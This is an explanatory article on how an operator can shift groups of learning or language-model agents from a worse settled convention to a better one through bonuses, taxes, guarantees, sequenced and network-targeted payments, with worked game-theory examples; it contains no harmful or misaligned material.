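# Moving settled conventions among agents by changing payoffs, taxes and sanctions

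## What a settled convention is and why it persists

A convention is a regular way of acting that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as enough of the others follow it. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because the other drivers do, and the same people would keep to the left in Britain. Groups of programs that learn by trial and error also form conventions, and researchers have observed language-model agents doing so when they interact repeatedly. A convention is settled when the group keeps following it while nothing outside the group changes.

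A group can stay on a wasteful or harmful settled convention even though every member would earn more under another. The operator, who runs the system, could rewrite the agents, or could leave them as they are and change what their actions earn. The levers for doing this are rewards, taxes, fines, penalties that agents impose on each other, and reputation scores. How strong a lever must be, and whether the group returns to the old convention once the operator withdraws it, depend on what kept that convention in place.

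### Lewis's definition

Most work on the subject starts from David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to eat at the same restaurant and don't care which of two it is.

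As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when:

- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would command the same conditional preference.

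Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The conditional preference explains why a convention perpetuates itself. The clause about an alternative matters to the operator because it means there is another convention the group could adopt.

Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for software agents, and conventions seem to form without it. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), conventions formed among agents that learned only by habit, without reasoning about what the others knew. The definition at the top of this section therefore doesn't require common knowledge. It also replaces "all but one" with "enough", a number that one can calculate for any particular game.

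### Old and New

Suppose the agents in a large group meet repeatedly in random pairs. Each agent plays one of two actions, Old or New, and earns the following payoffs.

| | Partner plays Old | Partner plays New |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Old | 3 | 2 |
| Agent plays New | 0 | 4 |

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses these payoffs in one of its examples. If both agents play Old, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both play New. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. New is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every agent a higher payoff than Old does.

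Old is also a convention in Lewis's sense, though not every safe choice is. In the stag hunt, hunters can chase a stag together or catch hares alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that hunting hare cannot be a convention on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter earns the same whatever the others do. By contrast, an agent on Old earns 3 when it meets Old and only 2 when it meets New, so it prefers that the others stay on Old.

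Let x be the share of the group on New. An agent on New earns 4x on average, and an agent on Old earns 2x + 3(1 − x), which is 3 − x. An agent on New therefore earns more when 4x > 3 − x, that is, when x is above 0.6. This tipping threshold is the share of agents that must follow the new convention before the rest can earn more by joining. The general formula in Mohammadi and colleagues' analysis derives the threshold from what a lone agent loses by switching. An agent that leaves Old alone loses 3 and one that leaves New alone loses 2, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

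If half of the others play each action, Old earns 2.5 and New earns 2. That makes Old the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action pays more against an even split. Old also has the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at a given equilibrium. When agents move towards whatever pays better, they all end up on Old if fewer than 60% start on New, and all on New if more than 60% do. With just two learners, each holding a belief about the other, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule if one belief is above the critical value and the other is below it, as Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*.

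| Share on New | An agent on New earns | An agent on Old earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 (a lone mover) | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last column shows that a group moving from Old to New earns less than it did under Old until 80% of its members have moved, and somebody has to bear that loss.

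A threshold of 60% is fairly low for games researchers give to language models. The two stag hunts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) have thresholds of 67% and 75%. In the main game of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents choose between a costly action, QUERY, and a safe one, LOCAL. QUERY is the better choice only when the partner chooses it more than 90% of the time.

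### Why nobody leaves

An agent that abandons Old by itself sees its payoff fall from 3 to 0. Even if it knows that New would be better for everyone, it still loses by switching alone, and no single agent can make the others switch.

Mistakes could in principle move a group out of a convention that deliberate choice would keep it in. Suppose 100 agents revise their actions one at a time, each nearly always choosing what currently pays best and occasionally slipping. Moving the group from Old to the threshold takes 60 slips, and moving it back from New takes 40. Mohammadi and colleagues show, for large groups, that as slips become rarer such a process spends nearly all its time at whichever equilibrium is harder to leave. For agents that care only about average payoffs, that is Old. (The 60% threshold would be lower for agents that like risk and higher for agents that dislike it.) When slips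 are rare, though, even 40 in a row take extremely long to occur, so either convention persists over any practical period.

Learning agents also keep to a convention because they gradually stop trying the alternative. A typical learner takes the action it currently rates best, except that with some small probability ε it picks at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that, with two actions, the learner updates its estimate of the favoured action at rate 1 − ε/2 and its estimate of the other at rate ε/2. If ε is 0.02, a learner that favours Old tries New once in a hundred choices on average. Designers commonly shrink ε during training, so these trials become even rarer. The trials that do occur discourage switching, because an agent that tries New while its partners play Old earns nothing.

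More exploration would not help here, because even if every agent chose at random, only about half would be on New, short of the 60% needed. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves a version of this for two learners. If exploration stays low throughout, the pair never leaves the basin it started in. A temporary burst of exploration pushes the pair close to an even mix, which lies in the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the pair stays in that basin after exploration fades. Old is the risk-dominant equilibrium here, so a burst can move learners from New to Old but not from Old to New.

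Exploration also helps explain why learners settle on the worse convention in the first place. When a partner slips at random, an agent on New loses 4 points, while an agent on Old loses only 1. Slips are frequent in tasks that need every agent at once, even if each agent rarely explores. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, a quantity discussed in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For ten agents at 5% each, it is about 40%. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (2023) describes independent learners in the stag hunt as often converging on hare. In the experiments of *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), learners rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and they reached it less often as the penalty for hunting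 alone grew.

### When the bad outcome is the only equilibrium

A group in which everyone does the harmful thing may not have a convention. It may instead face a social dilemma, in which the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma in *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026), two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. There is no tipping threshold, because defecting still earns more when 99% cooperate.

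The difference determines how long a lever must stay in place. If every defection is fined 2 points, cooperation becomes the better choice by 1 point. When the fine is abolished, defection is immediately better by 1 point again, however long everyone has been cooperating. In the game of Old and New, once more than 60% of the group has switched to New, the game's own payoffs favor New for everyone else too, and the group can stay there after the lever is removed. A system that keeps its new state in this way has hysteresis.

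The two situations can look identical from outside. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with professional hockey players who would not adopt helmets by individual choice. It quotes a magazine report that gives several reasons, including fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets put a player at a disadvantage. Ridicule would fade once most players wore helmets, so a temporary rule might be enough. If helmets really were a disadvantage, each player would still gain by taking his off, so the rule would have to be permanent.

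Raising the cost of an action can turn a coordination problem into a social dilemma. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* sets the cost of QUERY at 0.10. At any cost below 0.15, both agents choosing QUERY is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing LOCAL. Between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair would still earn more if both chose QUERY, but each agent would gain by dropping it while the other kept choosing it.

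However, agents that meet the same partner repeatedly and can react to its last move may sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note. The starting point then matters again, because repetition adds equilibria. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, for one family of learners and a certain range of patience, one equilibrium of the repeated game attracts between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points.

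### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents apply a fixed formula to the group's current split between actions and the payoff of each action. Best-response agents choose the action with the higher payoff. Logit-response agents are more likely to choose it, but not certain to. With a payoff gap of Δ in favour of New and a noise level η, they play New with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/η)). At η = 0.5, a large group playing Old and New has two stable states, one near each convention. At η = 1 it has only one, with about 6% of choices on New, so no lever could leave a lasting change. Theorists like these agents because their behaviour can be worked out exactly, but the agents notice a change in payoffs at once, which makes any lever look more effective than it is.

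Reinforcement learners never see the payoff table. They try actions, receive rewards and adjust, so a change in payoffs affects their behaviour only after they have experienced it. Köster and colleagues stress that when an outcome changes in value, habit-like learners have to experience it again before their behaviour changes. In their berry-planting game, even a population whose members all preferred red berries did not start replacing the yellow ones when it began in an all-yellow field, though they mention this result only in passing. The exploration rate is also decisive. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) finds a critical rate above which learners reach the same equilibrium from every starting point.

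Language-model agents read the payoffs in a prompt, so the operator can tell them about a new tax in one sentence, and they need no trial and error to learn that it exists. How they will respond is much less certain. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions that the classic theories of learning in games do not establish that language models update their beliefs as the theories assume. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change a game's equilibria, yet in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) the models' choices shifted with the scale of the payoffs. One older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, apparently misread small payoffs in a Vietnamese prompt and maximised its penalties. A threshold calculated from the payoff table is therefore a first guess for such agents.

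### Measuring whether a lever worked

Four measures capture how reliable a lever is.

1. The share of runs that move. A run is one complete repetition of the experiment, and a single group may tip by luck.
2. Whether the runs that move reach the intended convention. A group can leave Old and end up in a muddle, or on some third convention that nobody wanted.
3. Whether they stay there after removal. This needs a stated period of observation, because New in the running example is easier to upset than Old was.
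4. The cost. It includes what the operator pays out, what enforcement takes, what the agents lose to fines, and the dip in earnings on the way across.

The settle, change, remove test yields all four. The experimenter lets the agents play under the original payoffs until their behaviour stops changing, applies the lever, then removes it and keeps observing the agents under the original payoffs. Some groups should play the same number of rounds without the lever, because conventions occasionally change by themselves, as Köster and colleagues saw in their longer training runs. Exploration should follow the same schedule in both sets of groups, because otherwise a burst of exploration could be mistaken for an effect of the lever.

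Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume in their model that a group stays in its inherited equilibrium if that is still an equilibrium after the payoffs change. They cite habit, sunk investment and shared expectations as reasons, all of which are plausible for human institutions. The test can show whether a given population of agents behaves that way.

Many experiments instead have the lever in place from the first round, so they measure which convention a group reaches, not whether it can leave one. For example, if a lever lowers the tipping threshold from 60% to 40%, fresh agents that start out evenly divided will go to New, because 50% is already above the threshold. The same lever does nothing to a group that has settled on Old, where nobody plays New. Much of the evidence on learning agents is about reaching a convention; Peysakhovich and Lerer's simple two-player experiments, for instance,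 begin from random policies. If the lever is never withdrawn, an experiment also can't show whether agents have adopted New as a convention or play it only because the operator pays them to, since their behaviour is the same until the payment stops.

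## How large a change in rewards must be

Suppose the operator adds a bonus s to whatever an agent earns by playing New. With a share x of the group on New, an agent on New earns 4x + s on average, and an agent on Old earns 3 − x. New pays more when 5x is above 3 − s, so the tipping threshold is (3 − s)/5. Each 0.1 of bonus lowers it by two percentage points.

At a bonus of 0.5, the threshold is 50%. Any larger bonus makes New the risk-dominant equilibrium, because New is then the better choice when partners are evenly split between Old and New. At a bonus of 3, the threshold is zero. With a bonus above 3, New earns more than 3 against any partner, while Old earns at most 3, so an agent gains by leaving Old even if nobody else does, and Old is no longer an equilibrium.

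A bonus above 3 should move any group whose members notice it and prefer higher payoffs. Whether a bonus between 0.5 and 3 moves a group that has settled on Old depends on how often the agents make mistakes, who meets whom, and how they revise their choices.

### A bonus on New or a tax on Old

The operator can tax Old instead of paying a bonus for New. A tax t lowers what Old earns to 3 − x − t, so New earns more when x is above (3 − t)/5. Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi (2026) point out in *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* that, in general, a tax on the old action shifts the payoff difference by exactly t, whatever the partner does. Agents that know the payoffs and compare them therefore make the same choice under a tax as under a bonus of equal size.

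A bonus and a tax differ in who pays and when, though. If a bonus of 1 fails to move a group settled on Old, it costs almost nothing, because hardly anyone claims it. A tax of 1 that fails takes 1 from every agent in every round. Once the whole group is on New, the tax collects nothing, while the bonus costs the operator 1 per agent per round for as long as it lasts. During the switch, when 40% are on New, the group's average payoff is 2.2. A bonus of 1 raises that to 2.6, and a tax of 1 lowers it to 1.6.

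A tax on Old and a bonus for New also work at very different speeds when agents learn by trial and error. Suppose a learner rates Old at 3 and New at 0, and moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards each new reward. Under a tax of 3.1, its estimate of Old drops below 0 after 33 plays of Old, which takes little more than 33 rounds because it plays Old nearly every round. Under a bonus of 3.1, it needs 33 plays of New before it rates New above 3. If it tries New once in a hundred choices, that takes about 3,300 rounds.

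### Between 0.5 and 3

The theory of rare mistakes supports a bonus just above 0.5. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that occasional random errors drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can last in the long run. *Coalitional stochastic stability* summarises Peyton Young's work of the same year as predicting that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in two-action games with two strict equilibria. A bonus above 0.5 makes New risk-dominant and therefore changes the long-run outcome from Old to New.

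However, the long run can be very long. The table assumes 100 agents who meet at random, revise one at a time, and pick the worse-paying action in 5% of revisions. The last column gives the average number of revisions before a group that starts entirely on Old reaches the threshold.

| Bonus on New | Tipping threshold | Agents needed on New to tip the group | Agents needed on Old to tip it back | Average revisions before it tips |
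|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 48 | 52 | about 10^35 |
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 60 | about 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 80 | about 80 million |
| 2.5 | 10% | 10 | 90 | about 1,450 |
| above 3 | none | 0 | Old is not an equilibrium | each agent moves when it next revises |

With a bonus of 1, the wait would be about a hundred times the age of the universe, even at a million revisions a second. With a bonus of 2.5, each agent would revise only about 14 times on average before the group tipped. The larger bonus works so much faster because it lowers the threshold to ten agents. Mistakes already put about five agents on New at any moment, and random variation soon raises that number to ten.

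In a very large group, random variation averages out, so the bonus must lower the threshold below the share of agents who are on New by mistake. With an error (exploration) rate of ε, the bonus must exceed 3 − 5ε, which is 2.75 when ε is 5%. An operator that knows ε can calculate this bonus, and should treat 0.5 as a minimum.

A smaller change in rewards is enough if agents make more mistakes as the payoff gap narrows, as logit-response agents do. At the noise level η = 0.5, a large group has a stable state near Old only until the bonus reaches about 1.4. Beyond that, the group moves to New without needing a run of chance mistakes. Language-model agents can respond in steps rather than smoothly, so neither figure applies directly to them.

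The pattern of meetings can make a small bonus much more useful. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each plays only its two neighbours. An agent with one neighbour on each action earns 4 in total from New and 5 from Old, so a bonus just above 0.5 per meeting makes New the better choice. If two adjacent agents switch to New by mistake at about the same time, both will stay on it, and their neighbours will join them when they next revise, however long the ring is. With random meetings among 100 agents, nearly 50 would have to be on New at once. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the risk-dominant action is the long-run outcome on any network when all errors are equally likely, so the network affects how long the change takes but not which action prevails in the long run.

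The condition about errors matters. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a result by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that any stable state can be the long-run outcome if error rates differ in the right way. Suppose, with a bonus of 1, that agents err with probability ε when the group is near New but only ε² when it is near Old. The 40 errors needed to leave Old are then as unlikely as 80 errors of probability ε, while leaving New takes only 60, so the group spends the long run on Old despite the bonus.

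Agents may also differ in how willing they are to gamble on New. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, analyse groups whose members share one payoff table but differ in their attitude to risk. In their example, two agents who both take the better action earn 4 each, and two who both take the safer action earn 2 each. Risk-seeking agents make up 30% of the group and switch to the better action once about 2% of the group takes it. The other 70% are risk-averse and wait until about 88% do. The group can settle with the risk-seeking agents on the better action and the risk-averse agents on the safer one. The average payoff is then 1.97, which is lower than under either convention. By the paper's criterion for large groups, this split is also the long-run outcome.

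If all the agents in the running example were as cautious as that 70%, a bonus would have to exceed about 1.3, instead of 0.5, for them to choose New against an even split. The upper critical size stays at 3 for every attitude to risk, because above it the worst result from New is better than the best result from Old. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang instead consider making some of the agents more risk-seeking. They find that a minimum share of the group has to be modified, and that making those agents even bolder cannot compensate for modifying too few.

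### Status-quo inertia

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues assume that a group keeps its old equilibrium whenever that equilibrium survives a change in payoffs, which they call status-quo inertia. Under this assumption, small changes in payoffs are much less promising. In the running example, any bonus or tax below 3 fails completely, and one above 3 succeeds.

The paper describes this assumption as "intentionally reduced-form" and says that its historical cases illustrate the mechanism without testing it. One of its examples shows how much the required subsidy depends on this assumption. Two agents on the old action earn 3 each, and two on the new action earn 5 each. When the actions differ, the agent on the new action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A lone mover loses 2, so inertia keeps the group on the old action until a subsidy exceeds 2. But the tipping threshold is only 2/7, or about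 29%, so the new action is already risk-dominant, and the theory of rare mistakes predicts that the group will eventually adopt it without a subsidy.

Both predictions can be right at different time scales. If agents rarely err and meet at random, the waits in the table above are so long that an operator would only ever see inertia. If agents explore a lot, or meet only a few neighbours, the inertia prediction overstates the bonus needed.

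The paper uses the assumption to compare changes in payoffs with changes in what agents can do, and puts the comparison in terms of Old and New.

| Intervention | When it fails | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Change payoffs with a bonus or tax | Old is still an equilibrium, as it is below 3 | The change is large enough to end that equilibrium |
| Add a third action and leave Old available | Agents still do best on Old while others play it | The added action also makes leaving Old worthwhile |
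| Ban Old | Several actions remain and agents don't know which to adopt | The remaining game has one clear, efficient equilibrium |
| Replace Old with a designated successor | The successor creates a new coordination problem | The successor is efficient and an obvious choice for everyone |

A tax above 3 ends the old equilibrium just as a ban does, so it works equally well by the criterion of Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues, although they conclude that bans and replacements are often the better tools. In practice, the choice depends on which one the operator can impose. A ban requires the ability to block an action, for example by disabling a tool that agents call, but no estimate of the agents' payoffs. A tax requires that estimate, but it leaves Old available to an agent with an unusually good reason to use it.

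Adding a new option can work when it is attached to something agents already use. The paper's example is Zelle, an American payment service that banks built into their existing apps. Cards, cash and cheques remained available, but users did not have to seek out a separate system to use Zelle.

### Inertia as a switching cost

*Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) also models inertia as a switching cost κ, which agents following the logit rule pay whenever they choose an action other than the one they inherited. Against an even split, the two actions are equally attractive when the tax equals κ plus a term that depends on the payoffs, which is 0.5 for Old and New. For agents who make no errors, the tax that ends Old as an equilibrium rises from 3 to 3 + κ.

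The paper's numerical example makes the effect of a tax look more gradual than the model implies. It uses payoffs of 6 when both agents are on the old action and 7 when both are on the new one. When the actions differ, the agent on the old action earns 1 and the other earns 2. The switching cost is 1.5 and the noise level is η = 1. In the published table, the share on the old action falls from 78% to 50% to 22% as the tax rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* gives the same figures. The 78% and 22% do not solve the model's equation, and the 50% is a tipping point, so a group would not stay there. The equation has three solutions at each tax. The proof that there is only one solution does not apply here, because it requires the payoff differences, divided by the noise level, to total less than 4, and they total 10.

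| Tax on the old action | Published share on the old action | Stable share near the old convention | Tipping point | Stable share near the new convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 99.6% | 41.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.3% | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 98.8% | 58.4% | 0.4% |

A group that begins on the old action barely responds to a tax of 1. The stable state near the old convention disappears only when the tax reaches about 2.31, more than four times the critical value of 0.5 given in the papers. At that point, nearly the whole group switches at once.

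The correction also shrinks the advantage of a ban. In the published table, average payoffs are 6.20 to 6.34 under the taxes and 7.00 under a ban. With a tax of 2.4, which is enough to move the group, the corrected average before taxes and switching costs is 6.99. The papers prove that no finite tax eliminates the old action completely among logit agents, but only about 0.1% of agents still use it here.

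### A guarantee against moving alone

A bonus paid to everyone on New is wasteful, because agents on New need no help when their partners are on New too. The operator can instead guarantee a payment g only to an agent that plays New and meets Old, so it pays nothing once everyone is on New. An agent on New then earns 4x + g(1 − x), and the tipping threshold becomes (3 − g)/(5 − g). To make New risk-dominant, the guarantee must exceed 1, which is twice the ordinary bonus needed, because an agent facing an even split receives it only half the time. If the guarantee exceeds 3, New is the better choice against every partner.

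In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outside party that can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or collect fines. They assume only that no agent plays an action when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. They prove that, in any finite game where every agent has at least two actions, the lowest cost of bringing about a chosen outcome is the sum, over agents, of the most each could gain by departing from it alone. If that outcome is an equilibrium, nobody can gain that way, so the cost is zero.

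In one example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, each of which slows down if both agents use it. An outside party wants them to choose different providers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both pick the fast one and the second agent 10 if both pick the slow one. The first agent now does better with the fast provider whatever the second chooses, and the second does better with the slow one whatever the first chooses. They therefore choose different providers, and the outside party pays nothing.

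The theorem also gives the difference in cost between fixing a bad convention and fixing a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the operator must pay a total of 2 in every round for as long as it wants both agents to cooperate. Once a pair has moved from Old to New, the operator pays nothing to keep them there.

The operator does pay something during the crossing when agents move gradually. If one more agent in a group of 100 moves to New each round, a guarantee of 3.1 costs about 5,200 over the crossing. An ordinary bonus of 3.1 costs about 15,700 over the same 100 rounds and another 310 in every round after that, unless the operator withdraws it. Agents that keep making mistakes also trigger the guarantee. If 5% of choices remain on Old, it costs about 0.15 per agent per round.

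To offer a guarantee, the operator must see what both partners did, whereas for an ordinary bonus it needs to see only the action it pays for. It must also know roughly how much an agent loses by switching alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when agents have private information, a zero-cost promise is not possible in general. The guaranteed payment can also be too large. If it is above 6, a pair earns more in total by playing different actions and collecting the payment than by both playing New.

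The agents must also believe the promise. They need the most trust when the guarantee works immediately, because the operator then never has to pay and they get no evidence that it would. Agents that learn by trial and error don't need to believe the promise, but they respond only after the operator has paid them several times. When they first try New, they almost always meet agents still using Old, so the guarantee initially pays out almost every time, like an ordinary bonus.

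### Paying agents in sequence

The operator can also save money by paying some agents more than others. It can put the 100 agents in order and pay each one just enough to prefer New when everyone earlier in the order is on New and everyone later is on Old. The economists Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter have analysed such schemes in contract theory.

The first agent to switch needs slightly more than 3 because it would be moving alone. The second needs about 2.95 because one of its 99 possible partners is already on New. In general, agent i needs 3 − 5(i − 1)/99. The 61st agent needs no payment because it can already expect to earn more on New. The payments total about 91 per round. Paying the first 60 agents a flat 3 would cost 180, and paying all 100 would cost 300.

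Identical agents receive very different payments, and the 60th gets only about 0.02. The operator must be able to pay agents separately and stop them from trading places in the order. It also needs accurate estimates of the payoffs, or a margin on every payment. If it underestimates the loss from switching alone by 0.1 and adds no margin, the first agent refuses, and the later payments are too small to move anyone else.

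A small payment is worth accepting only if the earlier agents have switched, so agents that reason ahead must believe that the operator will pay those before them. With simpler agents, the operator can make the offers one at a time and wait for each agent to switch, so that the next responds to the new split. This takes longer, but the agents don't need to trust the operator.

### Targeting rewards on a network

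When agents meet only their neighbours, the operator can look for the agents whose switch would influence the most others. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, study agents that copy whichever neighbour earns most, or keep their own action if they earn most themselves. They consider games in which each agent earns more when its neighbours match its action, as is true of Old and New. They prove that if the network has settled before the operator starts rewarding New, no agent ever switches from New to Old. The network also settles in the same state whatever order the agents revise in, so the operator can test a proposed reward with a single simulation.

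Agents in this model choose actions by copying others, so they cannot adopt New while everyone plays Old, however large the reward. The operator must first get at least one agent to play New by other means.

On the ring, a lone agent on New earns nothing, while an Old agent whose neighbours are both on Old earns 6, so the lone agent's reward must exceed 6 per round before its neighbours copy it. Once they have switched, each earns 4, and a reward above 2 is enough for the next agent along to copy them. A best-response agent in that position, with one neighbour on each action, would need less because it gives up only 1 by playing New, and the operator can pay it directly. Imitation requires a larger reward because the agent compares the earnings from New with those of a neighbour still surrounded by Old.

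Riehl and colleagues compare two ways of rewarding agents. With a uniform reward, everyone on New receives the same amount, and the operator repeatedly halves a list of candidate amounts to find the smallest that works. With targeted rewards, the operator picks agents one by one. Their preferred method chooses the agent that gives the largest increase per unit of reward in links to agents on New, then lets the network settle before choosing again.

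In simulations on randomly generated networks of 20 agents, where exhaustive search could find the best solution, the proposed method needed an average reward of 0.064, against the optimum of 0.063. Choosing agents at random needed 0.086. Choosing the agents with the most neighbours needed 0.066, so an operator can get most of the possible reduction with a simple rule. The required reward also fell sharply as networks became more densely connected.

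All of these methods require the operator to know who interacts with whom, what each agent currently does and earns, and how agents revise their choices. The agents must see their neighbours' earnings with the rewards included, because a private payment would not persuade anyone else. They don't have to believe a promise about the future.

Targeting required much less total reward than a uniform reward in these simulations, but the saving shrank as the networks grew. Riehl and colleagues had previously found that the saving grew with the network when agents followed a best-response rule. An operator that doesn't know which rule its agents follow therefore can't tell from a small trial how much targeting would save in a large system.

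## Temporary taxes and payments that leave a lasting change

An operator that pays a bonus for New can stop paying once the group has switched if the agents always take the better-paying action, because New is an equilibrium of the original game. But learning agents sometimes make mistakes, which affect how large the bonus must be and whether the group stays on New after the bonus ends.

Logit response makes both effects easy to calculate. When a share p of a large group is on New and the bonus is s, New earns 5p − 3 + s more than Old. A logit agent plays New with a probability that rises with this gap, and the group is at rest when that probability equals the share already on New:

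p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(5p − 3 + s)))

Here β measures how strongly agents respond to payoffs. It is the inverse of the noise level η used earlier, so β = 2 means η = 0.5.

### Raising a bonus and withdrawing it

With β = 2 and no bonus, the equation has three solutions. The group can settle at about 0.3% or about 98% of choices on New. The third solution, at 67%, is a tipping point. It is higher than the 60% calculated for agents that make no errors, because some agents on New keep switching back to Old by mistake.

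Solving the equation for the bonus gives s = 3 − 5p + ln(p/(1 − p))/2. As p rises from zero, s climbs to a maximum of about 1.40 at p = 11%, then falls to a minimum of about −0.40 at p = 89%. If the bonus exceeds 1.40, there is no resting point near Old, so the group moves to New. It stays near New after the bonus is withdrawn, because s only returns to zero. To move the group back, s would have to fall below −0.40, which would take a tax of more than 0.40 on New.

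| Bonus on New | Share on New while the operator raises the bonus | Share on New while the operator lowers it again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| 1.4 | 9.8% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An operator that raised the bonus in steps and stopped at 1.4 would have seen only a tenth of the group respond, although raising it by another 0.01 would have moved nearly everyone.

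Noisier agents need a smaller bonus to switch to New, but they are less likely to stay there. When the noise level is above about 0.73, the group has no resting point near New without a bonus, so it drifts back to Old as the operator withdraws the bonus.

| Noise level η | Bonus that moves the group to New | Bonus below which the group returns to Old | Share on New after full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
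| 0.2 | 2.16 | −1.16 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 98% |
| 0.67 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 3% |

The operator also has to keep paying the bonus until the share of agents on New passes 67% (at η = 0.5), or the group goes back to Old. The next table assumes that the operator stops as soon as this happens and that each agent revises once a round on average.

| Bonus | Rounds until the operator can stop | Total paid per agent |
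|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | about 48 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | about 9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | about 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | about 1.3 | 1.4 |

The smallest of these bonuses that works is the most expensive. With a bonus just above 1.40, the group stays near 11% on New for a long time, because almost as many agents return to Old as leave it, and the operator pays those agents every round. A bonus of 2 moves the group past this point quickly. Average earnings, not counting bonuses, then rise from about 2.99 to 3.87 a round, so the gain soon exceeds what the operator paid.

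These figures are for large groups, where chance errors average out. In a group of 20 agents at the same noise level, a run of errors returns the group to Old after about 560 revisions per agent on average. With 100 agents, the return takes more than 100 million revisions per agent. An operator of a small group can expect to repeat the bonus from time to time.

### A proportional tax works like noise

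The bonus works because it raises the payoff of one action. A proportional tax takes the same percentage of an agent's earnings whatever it does. At a tax rate τ, the gap between New and Old shrinks from 5p − 3 to (1 − τ)(5p − 3). For a logit agent, this is the same as multiplying β by 1 − τ. A 50% tax on agents with a noise level of 0.5 makes them behave as if their noise level were 1. (A flat fee has no effect at all, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount.)

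In the running example, the group has settled on Old. As the operator raises a proportional tax on the group, the share on New rises to 1.2% at a rate of 25%, 6% at 50% and 47% at 90%. The share never reaches 50%, and it falls back to 0.3% when the operator abolishes the tax.

The tax cannot work here because Old is risk-dominant, meaning it has a higher payoff than New as long as partners play Old at least half the time. Noise can bring an agent's choices closer to an even split, but it can't make the agent prefer the action with the lower payoff. A group that starts out mostly playing Old therefore keeps mostly playing it at any tax rate, and returns to playing it almost all the time after the tax ends.

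If the group starts from New, the resting point near New disappears when the same tax reaches a rate of about 31%. The group then moves to Old and stays there after the operator removes the tax. An operator that has just paid to establish New should therefore be careful with any measure that scales down everyone's rewards, even temporarily.

A proportional tax can help if the operator combines it with a bonus. With β = 2, a bonus of 1 makes New risk-dominant but is too small to move the group by itself. If the operator also taxes all earnings, including the bonus, at more than 31%, the resting point near Old disappears and the group moves to New. The operator then has to remove the tax before the bonus. If it removes the bonus first, New stops being risk-dominant while the tax is still in force, and the group returns to Old.

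### When a uniform tax is enough

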